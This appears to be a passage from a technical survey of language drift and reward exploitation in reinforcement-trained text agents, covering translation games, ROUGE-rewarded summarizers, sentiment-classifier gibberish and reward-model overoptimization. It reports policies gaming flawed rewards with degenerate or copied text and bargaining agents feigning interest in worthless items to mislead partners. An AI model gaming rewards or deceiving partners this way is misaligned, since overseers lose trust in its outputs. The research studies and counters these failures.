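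Zhao and colleagues trained their word-by-word bargaining agent on the same schedule as Lewis and colleagues, with one imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. Its perplexity rose by 0.45 nats per word, compared with 0.07 for Lewis and colleagues' agent. The networks differed, so the comparison is loose, but the four-to-one ratio evidently doesn't guarantee fluent text. In MultiWoz, one imitation update per hundred improved the language but limited the reward.

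Latent actions slowed drift without stopping it. In MultiWoz, BLEU, which measures overlap with the reply a person actually wrote, fell from 19.1 to 12.8 with latent actions and from 18.9 to 1.4 for the word-by-word agent. A frozen decoder can also fail when it receives unfamiliar codes. When Zhao's team used continuous numbers as codes, training often became unstable, and they suspect that the policy had begun choosing codes the decoder had never learned to turn into text. The method also doesn't prevent agents from giving a fluent sentence a private use, and the tests couldn't detect this because they used simulated partners and automatic scores.

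### One executor with several instructors

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied pairs of agents playing a strategy game. An instructor picked one of 500 English instructions taken from human games, and an executor turned it into moves. The wording of the instructions was fixed, so only their meanings could drift. Both agents first learned by imitating human players, then trained together on wins and losses. After joint training, the executor sometimes built spearmen when the instruction called for swordmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger under the game's rules, so this misreading helped the agents win.

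A very small game shows how meanings can flip. The instructor sees one of two shapes and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button, and each shape has one right button. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the message that names the right button, and q the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both follow the ordinary meaning or both reverse it:

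success = p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

Training raises p when q is above ½ and lowers it when q is below ½, and p affects q in the same way. Suppose the executor starts at q = 0.7 and the instructor at p = 0.2. Training moves the instructor toward English, because the executor usually follows the ordinary meanings, and moves the executor away from English, because the instructor usually doesn't. Jacob's team prove that p and q both fall to 0 whenever their sum starts below 1, as it does here at 0.9. The agents then succeed every time, but they use "push red" to mean "push blue".

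The remedy is to add a second task in which the right buttons are swapped, with its own instructor and the same executor. If the two instructors start out alike, their influences on the executor cancel. Meanwhile, because the executor follows English more often than not, each instructor learns to send the message that names the button its own task rewards. Both instructors then train the executor toward English. The proof shows that an executor that starts out following English more than half the time keeps the ordinary meanings, however the instructors start. It covers only agents with a single adjustable number each and leaves more complex agents to later work.

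In the strategy game, they trained one executor on three versions of the rules, with a separate instructor for each version. To test for drift, they paired it with an instructor that had only been trained to imitate people. It won 60.7% of games, compared with 48.4% for an executor trained on one version. But the multitask executor had played three times as many games in training, and a single-task executor with the same total training won 59.2%. With three other unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor led by 2 to 4 points at equal total training.

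The researchers also counted how often an executor built a unit other than the one named. Summed over unit types, the probability of a wrong unit was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. By this measure, task variety reduced semantic drift by about a third, which is much less than the reduction proved for the toy game.

### Cases that strain the definition

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift by a formula. A policy's drift is the KL divergence from human language to the policy, averaged over prompts x:

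LD(π) = average over x of KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Nobody can compute P_human, the distribution of what people would write, so the experiments instead measure how well other models can follow the policy's text. The divergence KL(P_human ‖ policy) is barely affected by strange text as long as the policy still produces ordinary text too. A policy that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however strange the gibberish is. Perplexity on human dialogues has the same weakness. The divergence also counts as drift some changes that nobody would object to, such as a correct answer to a question that most people get wrong.

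The bargaining agents' repeated "i" is a shorthand that counts as drift, even though both agents responded to it correctly and so kept their reward. Chess notation also looks odd to outsiders, but a community of people reads it. Text that people can't read isn't necessarily a sign of drift, however. Sullivan and Koller describe 2026 work in which Zhu and colleagues prompted language models to compress text into a form that the models could still read but people couldn't. The models weren't trained to do this, so no policy had drifted. Showing drift therefore requires a comparison with the starting model under the same prompt.

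Some reasoning models switch between languages mid-text, which is harder to classify. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether to count it as drift, because bilingual people switch too. Each fragment may be good Chinese or English, so checking each one's grammar separately would find no errors. A sensible comparison would be with bilingual writers on the same subject. If a policy switches at points where they never would, the form of its language has drifted, and if a bilingual reader still can't follow the text, its use of language has drifted too.

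Deception, by contrast, is not language drift under this definition. Lewis and colleagues found agents that pretended to want a worthless object so that they could later concede it, a tactic that works only if the partner takes the words in their usual sense.

People also form conventions during a conversation. Two friends who have called a drawing "the ice skater" will keep doing so, and a stranger who joins them will not know what they mean. A language model can pick up such a convention from the conversation so far without any change to its weights, and the convention disappears when a new conversation starts. The conventions of Lazaridou's agents look similar in a single exchange, but they were stored in the weights. They carried over to every later game, and the people who played with the speaker had no part in forming them.

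## Drift measured in a French-English-German translation game

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift in a translation game between two networks. The sender translates a French sentence into English, and the receiver translates that English into German without seeing the French. The reward depends only on the German, so the English can drift during training. This drift can be measured by comparing the English with a human translation of the same sentence. Bargaining agents have no such reference, so researchers could judge their wording only indirectly, from the agents' perplexity on human dialogues or from how people reacted to it.

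### The game and its score

The sender and receiver were recurrent networks with one layer of 256 units, very small by later standards. The researchers first trained each network separately on its half of the task, using TED talks with human translations. They then trained the two together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. They used the French and German captions for this joint training and the English ones only for evaluation.

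For each French caption, the sender samples an English message, and the receiver computes how probable the human German caption is given that message. The sender's reward is the logarithm of this probability:

reward = ln P_receiver(German caption | English message)

If the German caption has a probability of e^−20 after one message and e^−25 after another, the rewards are −20 and −25, and the policy gradient favors the words of the first message. The receiver learns, by ordinary supervised training, to predict the German caption from whatever the sender writes, so it adapts even to wording that no English speaker would use. The sender starts out writing English, but it has no anchor to keep its messages in English, and an entropy bonus encourages it to vary its words.

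The sender had no incentive to end a message, so it tended to repeat the same token. Lee and colleagues therefore limited each message to the length of its French original.

They scored both languages with BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, calculate it from the shares of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference. They take the geometric mean of the four shares and penalize translations that are too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. In this game, German BLEU measures success and English BLEU measures drift, because a falling English score means the messages look less like the human captions.

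With a single reference, BLEU also gives lower scores to good paraphrases. "A pair of elephants" loses points if the reference has "two elephants", so a drop of a point or two doesn't necessarily mean worse English. Papineni's team found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and ratings by English speakers on 50 sentences translated from Chinese, but it was based on only five translators, three of them machines.

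### What happened to the English

Lee and colleagues trained each version of the pair three times and averaged the results. They kept the checkpoint from each run that did best in German on held-out captions.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
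| Both, plus language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus language model of captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, plus Wikipedia model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, plus caption model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| One network trained directly from French to German | none | 30.73 |

Joint training on the German reward raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training only the receiver raised the German score by 6.1 points and left the English unchanged, so most of the gain did not require drift. The other 2.1 points came only when the sender changed too, and that figure is rough because the German score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.48.

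Every version with an added constraint on the messages beat the unconstrained pair in German, and most kept far more of the original English, so even those 2.1 points did not depend on bad English. The sender drifted because the reward did not measure the quality of its English, and the strange code it developed was worse for the task than something close to ordinary English would have been.

One French caption says that an old man in a black jacket is looking at a table. The unconstrained sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The receiver translated this as an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, which is nearly right. It had evidently learned to infer the man from "teaching" or from the rest of the message. Under BLEU, 6 of the message's 13 words match the human caption, because the repeated "table" counts only once. Two of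 the 12 word pairs and one of the 11 three-word sequences also match, but none of the four-word sequences do.

Drift mostly affected small grammatical words. Lee and colleagues measured how often a sender produced a word that the human translation contained, using held-out sentences from the TED talks. The unconstrained sender produced "to" in 22% of cases and articles and similar words in 57%. Adding a language model and image grounding to the reward raised these rates to 62% and 74%. The rate for nouns was about the same under all the rewards, at 38% to 43%. This pattern makes sense if the reward is for German output, since a receiver can usually restore a missing article from the noun but can't guess a missing noun.

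The sender also used more distinct tokens across the held-out captions after joint training, 3,197 compared with 2,867 before. But the average number of distinct tokens per message fell from 12.0 to 9.2 because the sender repeated itself so much. Across all its messages, it used common words less and rare words more, which flattened the distribution of word frequencies. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words do less to help the receiver tell captions apart.

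Some words changed their meaning, which Lee and colleagues call token flipping. In one trained pair, the sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 held-out captions whose English version contains "child". For a child sitting on a rock formation, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the receiver's German output matched the human caption word for word. No training text linked the two words, so the pair must have created the link during joint training.

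It probably came about through the same kind of mutual adjustment that reversed "push red" and "push blue" in the two-button game. If the sender occasionally writes "punk" for the French *enfant*, the receiver sees it paired with the German *Kind* and learns to connect them. "Punk" then earns a good reward, and the sender writes it more often. The sender first has to produce "punk" a few times through sampling. The case shows that a word can change its meaning without any loss of reward, but not how improbable the new use was at the start, because Lee and colleagues do not report how often the pretrained sender made this mistake.

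### Rewarding form and meaning

Lee and colleagues tried to hold the English in place with an additional reward from a separate language model, trained only on English text:

reward = ln P_receiver(German caption | message) + β · ln P_LM(message)

The second term is large when the message is probable English, and β sets its weight. It raises the English score from 12.38 to 21.63 when the language model is trained on Wikipedia articles, and to about 25 when it is trained on image captions. The researchers applied the term once per message. Rewarding the probability of each word separately gave worse results, perhaps because the sender optimized for the frequent language-model signal and neglected the German.

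This reward can make the English fluent again, but it doesn't measure whether the English keeps the meaning of the French sentence, because the language model never sees that sentence. In a hypothetical example from Lee and colleagues, a sender that has to convey two elephants and a lion could write "democracy is a political system", which is perfect English, and the receiver could in principle learn to read it as two elephants and a lion.

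With the Wikipedia model, the sender produced "to" in 55% of the places where the human version had it, up from 22% before, but its rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In the caption about the old man, its English was good enough but left out that the jacket was black, and the receiver's German left out the color too. The sender also began using quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train many language models but rare in captions, so part of the new wording reflected patterns the scoring model had learned.

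The researchers used visual grounding to reward meaning. A network trained to match English captions with images scored how well each message identified the photograph that belonged to the French caption. A sender gets a poor score if it writes "democracy is a political system" for a photograph of two elephants and a lion, or if it calls a child a punk.

Grounding alone did little for the English, because the image network doesn't penalize bad grammar. Combining it with a language model gave the best results. With a language model trained on captions, the sender scored 26.24, the closest to the pretrained sender's 27.18. The rate for verbs rose from 18% to 26% and the rate for adjectives from 21% to 33%, and the researchers found no flips like "punk" in these runs. The language model alone made the messages slightly more probable as English than the combination did, but less like the human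 captions, so fluency by itself is a poor measure of drift.

The choice of English text for training the language model affected English BLEU more than the images did. Replacing the Wikipedia model with a caption model added 3.4 points, while adding grounding to any given language model added between 1.1 and 2.0. The image network had learned from English captions of Flickr30k photographs, so it also brought in some knowledge of how people describe such scenes. To address this objection, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on all the English sources together. Grounding still added 1.15 points, which suggests that it contributed something that more text did not. This grounding reward needs an image for every sentence, and most text has none.

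### Why a constraint on the messages raised the German score

An extra term in the reward can't raise the highest German reward the pair could reach, because an unconstrained sender is already free to write anything, including good English. If constrained pairs translate better, the constraint must have changed how they learned or how well they generalized to new captions.

The receiver had learned to read English from the TED talks before the game began. While the messages remain in English, it can use that knowledge, even for words that are rare in the captions. Once the sender drifts, the receiver has to learn a private code from 30,000 captions while the code keeps changing. In the colour-and-shape game, the agents that gave every object its own pair of symbols had a similar problem and could not describe objects outside their training set.

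Policy gradients also learn from very few of the possible messages. A vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens allows roughly 4 × 10^51 messages of 12 tokens, and the German reward alone gives the sender little guidance about which ones to try. Lee and colleagues argue that the constraints shrink this space to a more stable set of languages. The constraints may also have helped by giving better feedback about content, since grounding alone raised the German score by 1.7 points while the English drifted almost as badly as without it.

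These gains depend on the starting point. The sender was pretrained on talks but had to translate captions, so any information about how captions are written could help it a lot. Later work on the same game showed that a constraint can also be too tight.

### Seeded iterated learning

The language-model reward and grounding both need extra data and a hand-set weight for each term. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) instead draws on research into how languages change as one generation learns from another. In the linguist Simon Kirby's models, each learner hears only a limited number of examples. Patterns that a learner can reconstruct from a few examples survive this bottleneck, and irregular ones tend to disappear.

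Lu and colleagues turned this into a training procedure with two copies of the sender and receiver, which they call teacher and student. The student begins as the pretrained pair. One round in the translation game goes as follows:

1. Copy the student pair to make a teacher pair.
2. Train the teachers together on the German reward for 4,000 steps. Their English may drift in this phase.
3. Let the teacher sender translate French captions into English, always taking its most probable next word.
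4. Train the student sender, which still has its weights from the start of the round, to reproduce these translations. Stop after 200 steps.
5. Keep the student sender fixed and train the student receiver for 300 steps to translate its English into German.

The next round starts from the updated students, which is what "seeded" refers to. In most earlier work on iterated learning, each student started with random weights, which give a network no tendency toward English.

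Lee's version used a policy gradient. To get less noisy updates, Lu and colleagues instead used the Gumbel straight-through estimator, an approximation that passes the receiver's error signal back through the sender's choice of words. The unconstrained sender still drifted, so the noise of the policy gradient can't be the main cause of drift in this game.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Improbability of the English |
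|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 29.39 | 15.68 | 2.49 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 | 2.49 |
| German reward only, no length cap | 14.5 | 27.11 | 5.33 |
| German reward only, length cap | 23.41 | 26.94 | 5.04 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 4.05 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 2.59 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 2.51 |
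| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 2.15 |

The last column gives the average negative log-probability of the messages under a language model trained on captions, so higher values mean stranger English. Supervised self-play is the strongest alternative that Lu and colleagues tested. At every step, it adds a term to the German objective for imitating the human translations from pretraining, and the weight multiplies that term. This method resembles the imitation updates that the bargaining agents received on human dialogues.

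Seeded iterated learning had the highest German score and kept the English score at its starting level. Supervised self-play did nearly as well with a weight of 1, but with a weight of 0.1 the English drifted badly, and with a weight of 5 the pair lost about 2.7 points of German and gained 1.1 points of English.

The table also shows that the English BLEU score fell by 14.9 points without Lee's length cap and by 6.0 with it. Some of the difference comes from how BLEU works, since rows of extra full stops at the end of a caption lower the share of matching sequences. The capped messages were almost as improbable under the language model of captions as the uncapped ones. Compared with the pretrained sender's English, the average token became about 17 times less probable without the cap and about 13 times less probable with it. These ratios don't measure how probable the text is under the pretrained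 sender.

The uncapped messages included words that don't exist, such as "cfighting" and "acacgame". The sender assembled them from word fragments when it had to translate something rare.

### Why short imitation filters out drift

The procedure depends on the student copying some things faster than others, because a perfect copy of the teacher would include the drift. After 4,000 steps on the German reward, the teacher's translations contain changes that recur in many captions, such as better translations of common phrases, and oddities that affect only a few words or appear inconsistently. In 200 steps the student picks up mainly the recurring changes. It also starts from weights that already produce decent English, so changes that fit what it already does take less adjustment than changes that don't.

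Step 3 filters in a second way. The teacher always writes its most probable word, so the student never sees words that the teacher would produce only occasionally. A drifted form can pass to the next round only if it has become the teacher's most probable word.

Lu and colleagues tested this account in a simpler game, in which a sender names the five properties of an object and a receiver reconstructs the object. Contrary to their expectation, longer imitation of the teacher's most probable words did little harm. Longer imitation did make the language worse when the student imitated the teacher's full probabilities for every word. If the teacher's phase was very short, imitation kept interrupting task learning, and if it was very long, the teacher had already drifted by the time it wrote its examples.

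In the translation game, the researchers compared the English of each teacher with that of the student that had imitated it. In most rounds, the student's sentences were more probable English than the teacher's. Quality did not drop between rounds, though one might expect repeated copying to lower it.

The seeded students finished with higher German scores than all the faster learners and kept most of what the teachers had learned about the task. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the method helps only because the student changes more slowly than the teacher, in which case any method that slows the sender would help.

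Many rounds of filtering did not make the sender any more resistant to drift, however. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept improving.

After pretraining, nothing in the procedure refers back to the original model or to human text. Each student inherits from the last one, so small changes in the English could in principle add up over the rounds. Lu and colleagues discuss theoretical work on iterated learning, which found that learners that start afresh each time converge on a language that depends on their own biases and not on the original language. But learners that stay close to their teachers can, with high probability, remain near the original if the amount of teaching grows slowly with the number of rounds. Both results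 assume ideal Bayesian learners, which neural networks are not. The researchers also tried resetting the student to the pretrained model in each round as a safeguard, but the German score soon stopped improving.

They tried a KL penalty as well, with less success. The divergence from policy to reference splits into two parts:

KL(policy‖reference) = −(entropy of the policy) − (average of ln P_reference over the policy's messages)

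Penalizing the second part is the same as Lee's language-model reward, while penalizing the first part rewards varied wording. Both scores were worse with the full penalty than with no anchor, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the pressure toward variety. With only the language-model part, the sender did better than the unanchored sender in both languages but drifted further than with seeded iterated learning. The reference in this test was a general model of English captions with no access to the French sentence, so the test gives little evidence about a penalty that ties the sender to its own pretrained version.

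People broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English sentences. When the French was visible, they preferred the seeded students' English to the unanchored sender's in 88% of cases and to the pretrained sender's in 60%. The 60% result could easily be due to chance, because the French-visible test had only about 315 comparisons in total. When the French was hidden, people tended to prefer the pretrained sender's English, which was grammatical even when the translation was wrong.

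No method did well on rare words. The human caption for one photograph describes a man in a harness climbing a rock wall. The pretrained sender wrote "a man named after a rock man", and the seeded student wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". A sender that never learned to write about climbing has no good English on the subject to preserve, so errors like these reflect gaps in pretraining more than drift.

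### Adding human text to the teacher's phase

Later that year, in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) looked for weaknesses in both of the better methods. Supervised self-play kept its English for about 150,000 steps, then suddenly and reproducibly lost it. Their earlier comparison had used each run's scores at its best German result, so it would not have shown a collapse after that point.

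Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its trained sender assigned much lower probabilities to human English translations than the self-play sender did. Like Sullivan and Koller's formula, this measurement evaluates human language under the policy, whereas the fluency score evaluates the policy's messages under a model of English. A sender can score well on fluency while assigning low probability to much of ordinary human writing. Imitating only the teacher's most probable translation probably contributes to this, since the student doesn't learn the other good ways to say the same thing.

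Supervised seeded iterated learning combines supervised self-play with seeded iterated learning to remedy the weaknesses of each. The teachers train both on the German reward and on imitating the human translations, and the students then imitate only the teachers. Over five runs, the combined method matched the other two in German, had the highest English score and avoided the late collapse. It assigned higher probabilities to human translations than plain seeded iterated learning did, but lower ones than supervised self-play did. The extra imitation raised the training time for 200,000 steps from 18 hours to 24.

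Lu and colleagues also tried mixing the human text into the examples that the student imitates, but this made training unstable and very sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. They suspect that examples from two sources disturb the filtering, which relies on the student finding regular patterns in one language.

Supervised self-play collapsed late in the run even though it was anchored to human text throughout. Strengthening the anchor delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. The researchers compared the changes to the model's weights from the German reward with those from imitating the human translations. For most of the run, the directions of the two changes were unrelated. When the English collapsed, they began to point in opposite directions, which did not happen in the combined method.

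Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the texts. The human translations came from TED talks and the task text from captions, and word frequencies differ greatly between the two. The researchers say they don't know how conflicting updates would set off the drift. The timing would also fit the drift causing the conflict. Once a sender's English has moved away from human usage for some other reason, imitating human translations and communicating well with a receiver that has adapted to the new wording will call for opposite changes.

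## Degenerate text that a reward function scores highly

In the translation game, the sender's reward depended on the German, so strange English did little harm as long as the receiver could decode it. Many other rewards depend directly on the text the policy writes. For example, a program may count the words a summary shares with a human-written one, or a reward model may score a whole reply. If the score overrates some kind of bad writing, training makes that degenerate text more probable.

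Degenerate text earns more reward than ordinary wording, so rewriting it as good English would lower its score. The bargaining agents' shorthand had a different cause, because it earned no more than proper sentences would have.

Without an anchor, a policy can also lose variety even when the reward is perfect, a failure that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. The two problems often occur together. They list reports of lost fluency or variety in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation, all in models trained to maximize a reward.

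### Summaries scored by word overlap

ROUGE is an automatic metric that compares a summary with one that a person wrote for the same article. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, and ROUGE-2 the pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Like BLEU, ROUGE does not measure whether a sentence is grammatical.

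Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE-L as a reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a recurrent network to imitate human summaries of about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. In the reinforcement stage, the network wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by always taking its most probable next word. The update made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other and less probable if it scored lower. Another version combined this reward with continued imitation of the human summaries, which served as an anchor.

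The researchers then had people rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and imitation | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE scores and by far the worst readability. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opens with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation-only version's summary and 44.00 for the combined version's. According to Paulus and colleagues, short, truncated sentences toward the end were the most common problem. The published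 output may understate the damage, because at test time the program blocked any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary.

A little arithmetic suggests why fragments pay. The usual ROUGE-L score is

F = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the number of words in the shared series, m is the length of the human summary and n is the length of the policy's. One more word makes n larger, which lowers the score slightly, but it may also extend the shared series. The expected score rises whenever the chance of extending the series is greater than F/2. For a summary that scores 39, or F = 0.39, that means a chance of about one in five. A stray "in" or "the" near the end can plausibly meet that threshold, since most remaining sentences of the human summary contain such words. The standard ROUGE program also ignores full stops, so they cost nothing. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward,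 the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

Adding imitation lowered ROUGE-L by 2.2 points but produced the most readable summaries of all. On New York Times articles, it lowered ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by only about 0.2 points each. The policy's worst habits had therefore added little to its score, and even a modest incentive to write like a person was enough to remove them. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), on the same task, leaves the reward-only model's scores out of its comparison because of the readability problem.

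### Gibberish that a classifier rated as positive

ROUGE compares a summary with a particular human text, but a learned score makes no such comparison, and without an anchor the text can lose all connection with its subject. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this in a test where they knew the reward function exactly. They trained a small classifier to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log-odds that a text was positive as the reward. The policy, a version of GPT-2, read 32 to 64 tokens of a novel and wrote the next 24.

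Their main models had 774 million parameters. Each run used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, which gave about 1,950 rounds of sampling and updating. To study the effect of the KL penalty, they used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The further they allowed this policy to move from its reference model, the higher its reward and the less natural its text.

They also estimated the best reward that any policy could earn at a given divergence, by drawing many continuations from the reference model and giving the high-scoring ones more weight. After training on two million continuations, the policies still fell well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the policies' rewards kept rising, but the researchers could not practically estimate the optimum because the reference model produces the relevant continuations too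 rarely for sampling to find them.

With no penalty, the policy wrote gibberish. The published samples start from three unrelated passages, about a woman's love for a man, a quarrel over clothes, and an aircraft that exploded. The policy continued all three with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward function's average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

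The vocabulary may explain the classifier's mistake. Words like "easily" and "instantly", and exclamation marks, probably occur often in enthusiastic product reviews. A classifier trained only on real reviews can tell good reviews from bad ones by these features, and its training never required it to distinguish a coherent review from a meaningless string of such words and exclamation marks.

Ziegler's team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, with a target of 30 nats. Over 24 tokens, this is as much variety as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at every position. The continuations now differed from one another but were still nonsense, including "Love this ride instantly tightly", the names Liam and Chloe, and "prisingly", a fragment of "surprisingly". The average score was again about +8.0. The classifier's error can explain the nonsense, but collapse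 can't, because this policy wrote gibberish without collapsing onto a single string as the first policy had.

The pretrained model would almost never have produced these strings. If it gave each token an average probability of one in a thousand, which may be too high for "These These These", a string of ten tokens would have probability 10^-30. Two million samples would almost certainly not have included it.

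### Fluent text that still exploited the reward

The KL penalty prevented gibberish in this task, but it didn't correct the classifier. The penalized policy wrote ordinary sentences, some of which read more like a review than a story. One continuation ended, "I love that story. You should read it again." Ziegler's team then compared this policy with one whose reward model had learned from 5,000 human comparisons, and people preferred the second policy's continuations in 77% of cases.

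The team also trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty. The summaries were readable, but the policy had mostly learned to copy, which the team had not intended. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The people who made the comparisons still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries in 55% of cases for Reddit and 60% for news.

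Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons why people preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source. The instructions told people to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model, the copying model had 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. People may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent and mostly true, so they aren't degenerate text. But the error came from the human judgments, and a reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would also have rewarded copying.

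### The run with the wrong sign

While reorganizing code for the same project, Ziegler's team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, yet the text stayed fluent. They write that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language.

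Two reversals can leave the penalty working if the first one applied to the whole training signal, with the penalty included. This is the reading that fits the outcome. Write r for the score from the reward model and β · KL for the penalty:

- intended signal: r − β · KL
- whole signal reversed: −r + β · KL
- penalty reversed a second time: −r − β · KL

The second line rewards the policy for moving away from its reference model in any direction, so gibberish would score highest. The third line applies the penalty correctly and reverses only the goal.

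Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it ended. They suggested a device, like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would let any rater stop a training run that had gone wrong.

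The policy could satisfy both parts of the signal because its reference model had probably learned some explicit writing from the books it was trained on. At the usual target of 10 nats for the sentiment task, a policy can specialize in a class as rare as one continuation in 22,000. The anchor limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but doesn't ensure that the resulting text is good. A reversed reward with a working anchor produced coherent but unwanted text, while a slightly faulty reward without an anchor produced nonsense.

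### When predicted and actual preference part ways

People like the output of a lightly trained policy, but a heavily trained one writes nonsense, so further training must start to do harm somewhere in between. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues looked for this point in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by varying the penalty strength. They first trained GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained a reward model on human comparisons of pairs of summaries.

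The difference between two summaries' reward model scores is the predicted log-odds that people will prefer one to the other, so people should prefer a summary that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. The researchers set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, so they could use a policy's average reward to predict how often people would prefer its summaries to the human ones. They could then test this prediction by asking people to compare the summaries.

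Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying only the strength of the KL penalty. With a strong penalty, people liked the summaries more as the reward rose. With weaker penalties, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell increasingly short of it, an effect called overoptimization. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so people tended to give lower ratings to summaries that the reward model scored higher.

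The policy at the far end of the sweep was 250 nats from its reference model. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so the divergence was at least 5.2 nats per token, and a typical token was about 180 times less probable under the reference model than under the policy. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest contained complaints about damage to his fitness progress, swearing about the situation, and pleas for a change.

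Other summaries from this policy follow nearly the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent or a girlfriend's secrecy. Someone "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable compromise, this "negatively" affects two areas of life, and the writer pleads for help in misspelled slang. The researchers note that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, and the summary of the fridge post does mention the fridge. This reward model scored each summary together with its post, so the policy had to keep some of the content. The sentiment classifier scored text for its tone, and the policy trained with it wrote the same string whatever the story was about.

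The template probably exaggerates features that made summaries good in the reward model's training data. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, where a good summary often mentions a conflict, an attempt to resolve it, and a request for advice. People also tended to give higher overall ratings to summaries that covered more of the post. The final reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

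The reward models were accurate in other respects. When scoring a human-written summary and a copy that swapped the roles of the people mentioned, the final models gave the correct one a higher score 92.9% of the time at the smaller size and 97.2% at the larger. These tests cover mistakes in ordinary prose, so a model can do well on them without having learned anything about text unlike what people write.

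The early reward model was trained on comparisons of human summaries, summaries from models trained only to imitate, and summaries from lightly optimized policies no more than about 3 nats from their starting models. Its scores at 250 nats were extrapolations, which makes the failure less surprising. The researchers then collected comparisons of summaries from policies 4 to 19 nats out and added them to the training data for a new reward model. The final policies, trained against this new model, ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting models. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate. The new reward model also had more data overall, so the wider range may not be the only reason for the improvement.

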